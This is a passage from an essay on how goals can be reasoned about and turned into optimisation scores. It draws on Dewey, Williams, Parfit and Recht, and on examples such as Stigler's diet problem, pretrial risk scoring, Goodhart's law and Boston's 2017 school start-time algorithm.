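The specification is never complete. A claimant could be in hospital, or could have spent the money on a funeral, and the officials would have to think again. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, an article on medical ethics, argues that nobody can fully write down how moral conclusions depend on the facts of a case. If so, nobody can specify an end once and for all. Richardson's method does not require this, because people need only make an end as definite as the decision they face requires.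 The difficulty is greater for people who write software, because software applies the same instructions to cases that nobody foresaw.

### Dewey and the price of an end

The officials dropped the small debts only after they learned what it cost to collect them. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought all ends should be open to this kind of revision. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he recalled Charles Lamb's comic story of people who first tasted roast pork when a house burned down with pigs inside, and then kept burning down houses to get more. Their mistake was to value the pork, tasty as it was, without regard to what they had to do to get it.

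According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, John Dewey thought that people should test a value judgement by living by it and seeing whether the results are more satisfactory. He thought they make progress by revising their values in response to the widest consequences for everyone. He looked for support for values in human conduct, not in God's commands, pure reason or anything else fixed in advance.

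On Dewey's view, performance evidence can bear on a goal. To see how far, suppose that after a year the welfare office has these findings:

- The software found 160 of the 200 overpaid claims.
- In 120 of those 160 cases, the claimant had misread the same question on the form.
- Fifty of the 160 households fell behind with their rent after the office began to recover the money.

The first finding is a normal performance result, showing that the search works. Only the second is a reason to change the goal. If the office wants less overpayment, it would do better to rewrite the question, so "find overpayments" was a poor specification of "reduce overpayment" and "prevent overpayments" is a better one. Officials can draw this conclusion without adopting new values, because they already wanted to reduce overpayment.

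The third finding, like any evidence of harm, counts against the goal only for people who care about the harm. Officials who want to support people in need should slow the recoveries or stop some of them.

Performance evidence can therefore test the factual links between one end and another. It can show whether achieving a goal serves the wider end that people had in mind, and how pursuing it affects other things they care about. If a goal matters only because of such a link, evidence can discredit it completely. For example, if the only reason to recover overpayments was to help other claimants, and an audit found that none of the money reached them, the office would have no reason left to recover them. People value a final end for its own sake, so evidence cannot discredit it in this way. At most, it can show that pursuing the end does more harm to other things they value than they had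 supposed, and they then have to decide whether to continue.

Dewey also hoped that people could learn new values from experience, and not only how much to give up for the values they already hold. *Moral Reasoning* links this to John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living", in which people try something to see whether it works while staying open about what "working" means. To meet a government target, an office might begin writing to people who are missing out on money, and its staff might come to value the trust that this creates. But it is hard to know when such a change is an improvement, because people also get used to bad arrangements and report that they are satisfied. To tell learning from habituation, they need a standard other than their current satisfaction, and a sceptic will ask where that standard comes from.

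### Where reasoning about ends begins

Sceptics object that all such reasoning starts from an end that nobody has examined. The welfare officials assumed that they should support people in need. Cammack quotes J. L. Ackrill's remark that any piece of deliberation must take "some good, aim, or principles for granted". Aristotle insisted that deliberation had to stop somewhere.

Richardson agrees that every argument stops somewhere but denies that it always has to stop in the same place. The officials could take support for people in need as given this year, and next year ask whether the state should provide it or leave it to families and charities. They would then rely on other ends, such as independence or security, which they could examine in turn. In Garver's quotation, the "sovereign deliberator who declares closure" ends the argument, not some ultimate principle. Garver adds that this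 may be unwelcome, since an end that people establish by argument can later be revised. Some people may prefer to hold an end without argument so that nobody can argue them out of it, which is understandable for an end such as a ban on torture.

Richardson's reply shows that any single end can be examined, but not that the whole set is sound, since people who test each end only against their others could be wrong about all of them together. Scientists also begin from assumptions that they cannot all check at once, but their observations can surprise them, and it is unclear what could surprise someone about their ends. *Moral Reasoning* mentions the possibility that outrage is a reliable sign that an action is wrong, even a new kind of action, much as a trained chess player spots a threat in an unfamiliar position. But a chess player who misses a threat loses the game, while outrage has no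 such check, and people have felt it about mixed marriages as sincerely as about cruelty.

### Coherent and evil

A person's ends can also fit together perfectly when they are terrible. Suppose a minister wants to spend as little as possible on benefits, thinks poor people deserve their poverty, and wants to discourage others from asking for help. Software that finds people who will abandon a rightful claim fits all three and even links them together. A minister who followed Richardson's three steps conscientiously would arrive at this software.

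In *Ultimate ends*, Richardson works through examples of people reasoning about their final ends. He admits that, because these people start with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, he has to answer a "suspicion of circularity". Aristotle thought that vicious people misperceive what is good, so the best they can manage is "cleverness", a defective imitation of practical wisdom. This may be true, but it doesn't help in an argument with the minister, who could say the same about his critics.

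The method works better against real institutions than against an imagined villain. Ministers usually say that the system exists to help those who need it, rather than that poor people deserve to be poor, and often they believe it. A critic can then show that the extra form conflicts with a goal the minister already has. The objection from coherent evil shows that some people cannot be persuaded this way, but the method can still work in the ordinary case, where people have several goals and have not noticed that one undermines the others.

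### Williams on reasons and motives

Williams gives a deeper reason to think argument will not persuade everyone. He distinguishes two interpretations of the claim that a person has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if the action would serve some motive the person has, while on the external interpretation it can be true whatever the person cares about.

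For Bernard Williams, a motive can be a desire, a loyalty, a habit of judging things in a certain way, or an unselfish project. A motive that rests on a false belief does not create a reason. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, even though he thinks he has.

His example of an external claim comes from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of thought about what he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams argues that the family's claim is false, in roughly these steps:

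1. If something is a reason for a person to act, the person could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what they did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain their deliberate action.
3. So if Owen is to act on the supposed reason, he must first come to believe in it and acquire a new motive.
4. For the claim to be true, he would have to acquire this motive by deliberating correctly.
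5. But he has to deliberate from motives he already has. If they could lead him to the new one, his reason was internal all along, and if they could not, he has no rational route to it.

Philosophers disagree about how the argument works. *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* sets out four versions of the usual reading, finds weaknesses in all of them and proposes another. Fehige, who also bases rationality on desires, would reject the opening step. He thinks that rationality is an ideal, and that if people fail to live up to an ideal, that is "too bad for us, not for the ideal". If he is right, Owen's inability to be moved by a consideration doesn't prove that it isn't a reason, and Williams needs a different argument.

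Williams's conclusion still allows much reasoning about goals. Richardson accepts a form of internalism himself, and almost everything in his method is deliberation of a kind that Williams allows. Williams even remarks that using the imagination to change what people want matters in politics as well as in private life. But he rules out telling the contented minister that he has a reason to stop. In a later essay, Williams considers a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. Williams thinks one can call the man cruel, selfish or brutal, but if nothing in him would respond, it is a mistake to add that he has a reason to be nicer.

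### Parfit and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that some ends are irrational in themselves, however well they fit with a person's other ends. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on a Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he will hate it when it comes.

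Hume would have to say that this man's preference is no more contrary to reason than anyone else's, which most people find hard to accept. The man has no false belief to correct, and he could make perfectly consistent plans around his indifference, so if he is irrational, the fault must lie in the goal itself. Parfit concluded that agony gives people a reason to avoid it, whether or not they now want to. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, class Parfit as a realist, someone who thinks there are facts about what people have reason to do before anyone deliberates. They note that realists find it hard to explain how recognising such a fact can by itself lead a person to form an intention, which is close to Williams's complaint about Owen's family.

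A sceptic can answer that the man is very odd but not irrational, or that nobody should trust their reaction to a person so unlike anyone they have met. A more interesting reply draws on Fehige's theory that to desire something is, roughly, to be pleased when one imagines it fully. Fehige also argues that nobody can fully imagine a pleasant state without feeling it, so everyone has some desire for every pleasant state. The same argument seems to work for pain. If so, the man could not fully imagine Tuesday's agony without suffering some of it, and he would then want to avoid it. On this theory, his own desires give him a reason to choose Wednesday.

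Even if Parfit is right, his example condemns few of the goals that institutions pursue. The man's preference is irrational because it depends on a distinction that nobody could think important. A welfare office would make the same kind of mistake if it cared about hardship only among claimants with even reference numbers. But officials who put taxpayers before claimants, or overpayments before underpayments, can give some reason for their choice. Parfit's example matters because a single irrational end refutes the claim that no end can be irrational. To judge a real objective, people still have to weigh the reasons for and against it.

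### If the sceptic is right

Even if Parfit is wrong and every reason depends on what somebody already cares about, people could still object, as Hume's followers do, to a goal that rests on a mistake or defeats something its supporters want more. They could also show that the goal requires greater sacrifices than its supporters realised, or that its supporters have never properly imagined what it does to people. Two officials who disagree about overpayments and underpayments probably both want to support people in need, and they can make a lot of progress by working out together what that involves.

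If the sceptic is right, it matters when people share no relevant end. Critics may be unable to persuade a minister who cares only about saving money, and the outcome of their dispute with him then depends on who has the power to get their way. They can still argue with his colleagues and the voters, most of whom care about other things as well, and try to get him removed from office.

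## What is decided when a goal becomes a score

Officials who have agreed on a goal still have to express it in numbers before software can optimize for it. Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that choosing how to score decisions also determines which decision counts as best, leaving only calculation. He calls this metrical determinism. Any value judgements in the score are made before the software runs, and testing the software against the same score will not reveal them.

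### The cheapest adequate diet

Recht is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his book *The Irrational Decision* (March 2026) is a history of this kind of calculation. According to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, one of the book's early examples is the search for the cheapest diet that would keep an American healthy.

The economist George Stigler published an answer in 1945. He took nine nutritional requirements, including calories, and the prices of 77 foods, and looked for the combination that met every requirement for the least money. For a man weighing 154 pounds, at 1939 prices, he arrived at this:

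| Food | Amount per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | $13.33 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | $3.84 |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | $4.11 |
| Spinach | 23 lb | $1.85 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | $16.80 |
| Total | | $39.93 |

Stigler had no method for finding the exact minimum cost, so he relied partly on trial and error. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators reworked the problem to test a new procedure by the mathematician George Dantzig, as Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) recounts. After about 120 person-days of work, they found the true minimum was $39.69, only 24 cents less than Stigler's figure.

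Better calculation could save 24 cents, but the choice of what to count affected the cost much more. Dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as Stigler's because they also accounted for taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. Stigler deliberately left these out to separate physical need from culture, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone."

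The choice of diet can affect people's lives when it is used to set a poverty line. The first official American poverty line, in the 1960s, was roughly the cost of a cheap but adequate diet multiplied by three, because the average family then spent a third of its income on food. At 1939 prices, a line calculated this way from Stigler's diet would be about $120 a year for one man. If it were based on the dieticians' diets, it would be $240 to $360, and many more people would count as poor.

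In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to use a computer to plan his meals. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and asked for the diet that would make him feel fullest, which he measured as the weight of the food minus its water. The computer's diet included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and spat them out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes, and the next diet included two pounds of bran. The one after that included two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne then put him on a diet she planned herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

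Dantzig noticed what his formula had left out because he planned to follow the diet it produced. A colleague had thought he was crazy to try, since they normally solved such problems for other people to follow. Officials who write a formula for benefit claimants are also writing it for other people, so they may not find out for a long time what they left out.

Adding limits makes a diet easier to eat, but someone still has to decide what the diet is for. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* reverses Stigler's problem by looking for the diet people would like best within a given budget. In an interview with the BCG Henderson Institute, *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht says he understands why people try to capture their rules in such a formula, but that it is "so hard to write down all of" them.

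### How a score fixes the best forecast

Recht's argument for metrical determinism uses standard decision theory. Suppose a court wants to predict whether each defendant will reoffend. Let *y* be 1 if the defendant reoffends and 0 if not, and let *p* be the prediction. A scoring rule *S*(*p*, *y*) gives each prediction a penalty once the outcome is known, and the court judges forecasters by their average penalty over all defendants. The best predictions follow in three steps:

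1. The forecaster sees only what is in each defendant's record, so people with identical records have to get the same prediction. The forecaster can therefore sort defendants into groups by record.
2. If a share *q* of a group reoffends, the group's average penalty is *q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).
3. The overall penalty is the average of the group penalties, weighted by the size of each group. A prediction for one group doesn't affect any other, so the forecaster does best by choosing the *p* that makes the penalty smallest in each group.

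The group's penalty depends only on *q*, *S* and *p*, so the best prediction depends only on the group's rate of reoffending and the chosen score. Nobody knows the rate for future defendants, so forecasters use the rate among past defendants with the same record. This works as long as future defendants reoffend at about the same rate.

A common choice is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the prediction and the outcome. The group's average penalty is then:

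*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the rate itself. If 30 out of 100 people in a group reoffend, a forecast of 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25.

If the penalty is instead the unsquared gap between prediction and outcome, the average for this group is 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is smallest when *p* is zero. A forecaster would then do best by predicting that nobody in the group will reoffend, although 30% will. Statisticians call a score "proper" if forecasters do best by reporting the true rate, and a court that wants honest forecasts has a good reason to use a proper score.

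The score also depends on what the record includes. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people have jobs and 5 of them reoffend, compared with 25 of the 50 who don't have jobs. If the record includes employment, the single forecast of 0.3 becomes 0.1 for people with jobs and 0.5 for people without, and the average Brier penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The forecasts have improved, but the court still has to decide whether it is right to hold unemployment against a defendant.

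### Release or detain

The court also has to turn its forecast into a decision. Suppose it can release a defendant before trial or detain them, and the chance of reoffending is 30%. Let the harm of detaining someone who would not have reoffended be 1, and the harm of releasing someone who does reoffend be *c*. The average harm is then 0.3 × *c* if the court releases the defendant and 0.7 if it detains them.

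| How bad is a wrongful release, compared with a wrongful detention? | Average cost of releasing | Average cost of detaining | Lower cost | Detain if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.3 | 0.7 | Release | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 0.6 | 0.7 | Release | 33% |
| Five times as bad | 1.5 | 0.7 | Detain | 17% |

The forecast is the same in every row, and only the values differ. The best decision changes from release to detention when a wrongful release becomes more than two and a third times as bad as a wrongful detention. In general, if a wrongful release is *c* times as bad as a wrongful detention, detention is the better decision when the risk is above 1/(1 + *c*). More data might show that the risk is 25% or 35%, but they could not show what *c* should be. A court that sets *c* at 5 is prepared to detain six people who each have a risk of just over 17%, although about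 five of them would not have reoffended.

The table also contains a less obvious value judgement, because it assigns no harm to detaining someone who would have reoffended. The law presumes that defendants are innocent before trial, and they can lose a job or a home by being jailed, whether or not they would have reoffended. Suppose instead that every detention has a harm of 1 and a wrongful release has a harm of 3. For a defendant with a 30% chance of reoffending, release has an average harm of 0.9 and detention has a harm of 1, so release is better. By the table's method, detention would have an average harm of only 0.7 and would be the better choice.

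Giving the court only two options is another choice. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that American judges can also release people under supervision or set bail. They report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. Other reforms often accompany such tools, so it is hard to tell how much of such a fall the software caused. Voters in California rejected a similar proposal after campaigners warned about inaccuracy and bias.

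### Formulas against experts

Metrical determinism helps explain why formulas so often match or beat experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this finding famous in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared formulas with specialists who had the same information, on questions with few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole.

His earliest example was a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. On each kind of prediction, Burgess's method did about as well as the better of two prison psychiatrists, although only the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Burgess hoped the method would lead to a more liberal parole system.

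*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. Recht reports that formulas were clearly better in 46% of the 136 comparisons, the two were close in 48%, and experts were clearly better in under 6%. A later review of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods in 52% and experts in 10%. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, the experts' training and experience made no measurable difference to the formulas' lead.

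People usually defend experts by saying that they notice things a formula misses. Meehl gave the example of a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A person would see that he is likely to stay at home. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes spot such things, but wanted to judge them by how often their guesses were right overall. Recht thinks that formulas win by this standard almost by definition. If people judge predictions by their average success, the best method is the one that maximises it, and finding that method is a job for statistics.

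Mathematically, nobody restricted to the same records can beat the best possible formula, but a real formula may fall well short of it because it rests on too little data or because the population has changed. The 136 comparisons therefore add real evidence that formulas predict well. They cannot show that average success is the right standard, because every comparison used that standard to judge the predictions.

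When experts rejected a score because "this one is different", Meehl wanted to know how often they had been right when they said this before. If they had done worse than the formula, he saw no reason to listen to them. Experts can't answer this by insisting that every case is unique, because their own confidence also comes from past cases, as the epidemiologist Bradford Hill pointed out in 1952.

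The reply works against an expert who is making a prediction. But a judge might accept that a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending and still release him, because the likely offence is shoplifting and he has a child to look after. She is not claiming to predict better than the formula, so her forecasting record is irrelevant. She still owes the public an explanation, but anyone who criticises it will have to argue about what matters rather than count her correct predictions.

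### Where values enter a formula

It is easy to overlook the value judgements in a formula that someone else has written. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, follow the process from the first model to its use in the world, and identify six kinds of problem:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a value, or giving it the wrong role | A shirt company minimises the cost of cloth and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions |
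| Drawing the decision too narrowly | A transport authority sets road tolls and car-sharing lanes separately, although each affects the other |
| Overlooking other people's aims | A company board without a union member spends the earnings on dividends |
| Measuring badly | Investment software favours the assets whose returns it has estimated least accurately |
| Solving an easier problem | Analysts simplify a problem to make it solvable, then call the answer optimal without mentioning this |
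| Using "optimal" as a justification | A manager calls a staffing plan optimal without saying what it is optimal for |

Even people who agree on which values to include may disagree about their roles. A city could pay private companies to run buses, in which case the companies would maximise profit while providing a required minimum of access to poorer districts. Or it could run the buses itself and maximise access within a budget. Both formulas include money and access. Suppose there are three possible timetables:

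| Timetable | Profit | Residents near a bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| A | £10 million | 60% |
| B | £4 million | 80% |
| C | £0 | 95% |

If the contract requires the company to serve at least 60% of residents, the company will choose timetable A. A public agency that only has to break even will choose C. Laufer and colleagues warn that when designers treat an ethical aim as a constraint, the best solution often only just meets it. The city could also get timetable C from a private company by raising the minimum to 95%, if a company would take the contract. The level of a constraint can therefore matter as much as the choice between constraint and objective.

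A value may be better treated as a limit than as the objective. A car is safest when it never leaves its parking space. Car companies advertise that they want to build the safest cars, but in practice they limit danger while pursuing speed, comfort and profit.

The last problem in the list bears most directly on whether a goal is justified. If someone replaces "minimise" with "maximise" in a formula, the software will find the worst result by the old standard and report it as optimal. People can also write a formula to fit a decision they have already made. An official who has decided to close a local benefit office could give closure a score of 1 and every other option a score of 0, which would make closure the optimal policy. "Optimal" means that an option did best by some standard, so anyone deciding whether to choose it has to look at the standard.

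### Seven objections to predictive systems

Putting a goal into a formula also has advantages. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, admit that committees often write rules with vague goals without ever testing whether they work, and that interest groups get their preferences added. Human judgement can be inconsistent and biased. A formula at least puts the target in writing, where people can criticise it.

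They nevertheless object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction. Their seven objections are:

- **Prediction and decision.** A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. High bail for someone who is likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely still.
- **Poor targets.** The target is often a poor proxy. A salesperson's figures don't reveal how they treat colleagues.
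- **Different populations.** A tool built on 1.5 million American court cases went into use in some places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common, and courts there detained too many people.
- **Limits to prediction.** A simple model with two facts about each defendant predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
- **Unequal errors.** Adjusting the algorithm cannot make it meet every fairness criterion at once.
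- **Costly appeals.** Proper appeals take up the time that automation was supposed to save. A Dutch welfare system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud, and many had no way to challenge incorrect data.
- **Strategic behaviour.** People change what they do in order to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues looked for all seven problems in eight systems, including tools for hiring, lending and child protection, and found at least partial evidence in every case. Some of that evidence comes from similar systems or the researchers' own analysis, because the companies publish so little. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, rather than critics having to prove repeatedly that it is.

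Wang and colleagues' argument is mainly about performance. In the 2024 version of their paper, they write that the problems cause this type of system to "fail on its own terms", meaning it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. They treat keeping those promises as a minimum condition for legitimacy. A developer who answered every objection would still have to defend the system's goal.

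One of their own examples illustrates the difference. The invented state of West Dakota replaces its minimum driving age with a rule that licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of accidents. The scheme goes wrong in many ways; for example, families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. But even if it worked and accidents fell by the promised 15%, a sixteen-year-old who had passed the test could still object to being refused a licence over accidents that other people like her tend to have. The state might have a good answer, since an age limit also judges people by their group, but more accurate predictions would not provide it.

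### A failing proxy and a wrong goal

Coston and colleagues suggest that designers test a proxy by imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future, deciding what they would ask it, and comparing that question with what their data contain. A child-protection office would ask whether a child will come to harm in the next year. Its records may show only whether someone reported the family again, and people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, regardless of the actual danger to the child.

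Another possible proxy is whether the authorities later removed the child from home. Researchers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that children they scored as being at higher risk of removal were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. This is some evidence that the proxy tracks harm, although the office sees removals only among families it has investigated.

The oracle can also help separate a bad proxy from a bad goal. Suppose it answers the designers' question perfectly and nobody can deceive it. Any objection that disappears was about the proxy, and any that remains is about the goal or what people do to achieve it.

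Goodhart's law is about proxies, which stop being good measures once people aim at them. In the standard story, the colonial British government offered a bounty for dead cobras to reduce the number of live ones, so people bred cobras. The government's goal was reasonable, and the number of dead cobras might have been a fair guide to progress before the bounty.

Optimizing for a proxy can also make it fail when nobody is cheating. Suppose ten investments will all return 5%, but an analyst's estimates range from 1% to 9%. Software that looks for the highest estimated return will pick the investment the analyst overestimated most. Vinegar got into Dantzig's diet in a similar way, because the program searched for the most filling food and an error in the data made vinegar look filling.

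Life Years from Transplant, a score proposed for allocating kidneys in the United States, was open to both kinds of objection. It would have ranked patients partly by how long they would live after receiving a kidney. Wang and colleagues explain that patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, and so less reason to look after their kidneys. This incentive was one reason the proposal failed, and it is an example of Goodhart's law.

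Suppose that patients couldn't affect when their kidneys failed, and that an automated system knew exactly how long each would live. A kidney would give a 30-year-old 30 more years and a 60-year-old 10, but the 60-year-old has waited longer. A rule that maximises years of life gives the kidney to the younger patient. One can argue that this does the most good, that both patients have an equal claim to go on living, or that the one who has waited longer should come first. Perfect measurement would remove the problem of gaming, but people could still disagree about who should get the kidney.

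The remedies also differ. Officials can respond to the gaming of a proxy by changing the measure or combining it with others, but when the goal itself is wrong, gaming can do good. If claimants learned how a benefit office identified people likely to abandon a rightful claim, they might disguise the signs. The score would then stop working, as Goodhart's law describes, and its failure would protect them.

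### When a formula suits the job

Recht accepts optimisation under certain conditions. Kun (2026), a critical but partly sympathetic reviewer of Recht's book *The Irrational Decision*, summarises them. Success has to be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, and the problem has to be expressible as an optimisation. The people with a stake in the result have to agree that a mathematical answer is good enough, and everyone should keep the power to change the rules. Microchip design is one of the book's successful cases.

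In *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho recognises the temptation to ignore such conditions and writes that people in his field often invent an incorrect proxy and declare it the perfect objective. He ends with a line from Recht's book, "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose", which is close to Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing.

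Kun objects that computers have little to do with most of the book's examples, which people could have worked out by hand. He points out that the scheme matching American doctors with hospitals once relied on a hectic day of phone calls. This is a fair criticism of a book about giving computers the power to choose, but it supports the argument about scores. Stigler left taste out of his diet calculation without a computer, though a computer makes it easier to apply one person's formula to millions of people.

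Meeting the book's conditions would show that a formula suits a goal, but not that the goal is good. For example, software that finds people who will abandon a rightful claim could have a clear, measurable and stable definition of success. Whether it met the condition about agreement would depend on whether the minister asked the claimants.

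## The limits of optimisation in designing institutions

A school system serves many people with different aims, and it may have no single objective to optimise. In 2017, Boston officials used an algorithm to redesign the city's school timetable, after asking thousands of families for their views. The algorithm did well by the officials' own measures. The School Committee approved the new times unanimously, but the superintendent dropped them about two weeks later, after protests.

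### Boston's new timetable

School start times affect busing costs because one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start at different times. In 2016 Boston spent $120 million on 650 buses for nearly 30,000 students, according to The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*. Most start times dated from 1990, when the city divided its schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years, but the city never enforced this. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that by 2017, 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poorer health and worse results in teenagers.

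Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first wrote a program to plan the bus routes. Its routes needed only 530 buses with the old start times. The district removed 50 buses in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

They then extended the program to choose start times. After its consultation, the district had settled on four aims: start more high-school students after 8:00, send fewer elementary students home after 4:00, give priority to schools with many children who have special needs, and save money for classrooms. It wanted to do all this equitably. Officials also considered "minimizing overall change in the system", but preferred the other aims.

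The program gives every timetable a score. Each school has a penalty for each possible start time, and each pair of schools has a penalty based on how hard it would be for one bus to serve both. The total score is an average of the aims, weighted by the officials' priorities. The program changes the times of a few schools, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs before the district chose a timetable.

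| | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High-school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% | About 54% |

About 54% of students in the other main racial groups would also have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular time, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The district expected to save up to $18 million for classrooms.

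Families learned how this would affect them only when the district published a start time for each school. The plan changed start times at 84% of schools. Judy Grant, a parent, told CBS News that her school would move from 9:30 to 7:15, and that children who stayed for the after-school programme would be at school for over 11 hours. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters at a committee meeting carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". The plan had supporters too. WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) quotes a mother of three who looked forward to having her children home earlier, and reports that many high-school students celebrated online.

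One explanation is that privileged families were defending their advantages. Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the designers showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, although white families make up about 15% of the school population.

But the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, also opposed the plan, as did a lawyers' group and a community council from East Boston. Their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* (Lawyers for Civil Rights) points out that more than two-thirds of black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so they would find it harder to collect a child at 1:15 or pay for care until the evening. The district's figure of 54%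 and the groups' figure of two-thirds can both be right, because the district counted students of all ages and the groups counted only elementary pupils. The district and the groups also disagreed about what equity is. The district spread the good times evenly, while the groups wanted it to consider how much a bad time would harm each family.

In a letter that WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* prints in full, the superintendent maintained that the new times would have achieved the district's academic goals. He withdrew them because they disrupted family life more than officials had intended. None of the district's four aims was to avoid a 1:15 finish. Ito says the designers could have added a limit to rule out such early finishes.

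### A problem with no final statement

Adding that limit would have changed the timetable, but somebody would then have had to work out what else the formula lacked. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the design theorist Rittel and the city planner Webber (1973) argue that this is normal in planning. They call a problem "tame" if, like forcing checkmate in five moves, it is clearly defined and the person solving it can tell when she has succeeded. They call social policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil.

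A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because people cannot describe it fully without some idea of how to solve it. "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (Rittel and Webber, 1973) gives poverty as an example. If people are poor because the economy is weak, the problem is a shortage of jobs, and if they are poor because they lack skills, it is a shortage of training. Each description leads to a different programme with a different measure of success.

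A wicked problem also has no stopping point. Planners can always look for a better answer, and they stop because they run out of time, money or patience. They also cannot experiment freely, because people have to live with each attempt, and a later correction does not undo a year in which a child had to get up at 5:30 for school.

Rittel and Webber conclude that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions to social problems "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". Boston's bus routes are a good example. Once people had fixed the start times, the longest acceptable ride and the longest acceptable walk to a stop, finding the fewest buses was almost a tame problem, and the city kept the new routes after it dropped the new start times. But the problem stays tame only while people agree on those limits. In 2023 a school district in Kentucky used a company's AI to cut its bus routes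 from 730 to 600, which resulted in a "transportation disaster". *AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, questions whether the AI was to blame, since cutting so many routes was bound to make others much longer.

Some statements of a goal are better than others, even if none is final. A description of Boston's problem that ignored when five-year-olds go home was worse than one that included it, as parents showed within days. Officials can improve a goal in this way, much as Richardson recommends, but they cannot know that they have finished.

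### Three voters and no winner

People may agree on the problem and the options yet have no collective preference for software to maximise. Suppose three committee members are choosing between a timetable that gives teenagers more sleep, one that keeps the present times, and one that saves the most money.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Sleep | Present times | Savings |
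| Sam | Present times | Savings | Sleep |
| Tara | Savings | Sleep | Present times |

Rosa, Sam and Tara are voting on three timetables: one that favours sleep, one that favours savings, and the present one. Rosa and Tara prefer the sleep timetable to the present one, Rosa and Sam prefer the present one to the savings timetable, and Sam and Tara prefer the savings timetable to the sleep timetable. Each timetable therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

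If the committee votes on two timetables and then puts the winner against the third, the third wins, whether it is the sleep timetable, the savings timetable or the present times. The order of voting therefore decides the result, and a chair who knew the members' preferences could get whichever timetable she liked.

No objective function can represent this majority's preferences, because it would have to score sleep above the present times, the present times above savings, and savings above sleep. The group's preferences form this cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent.

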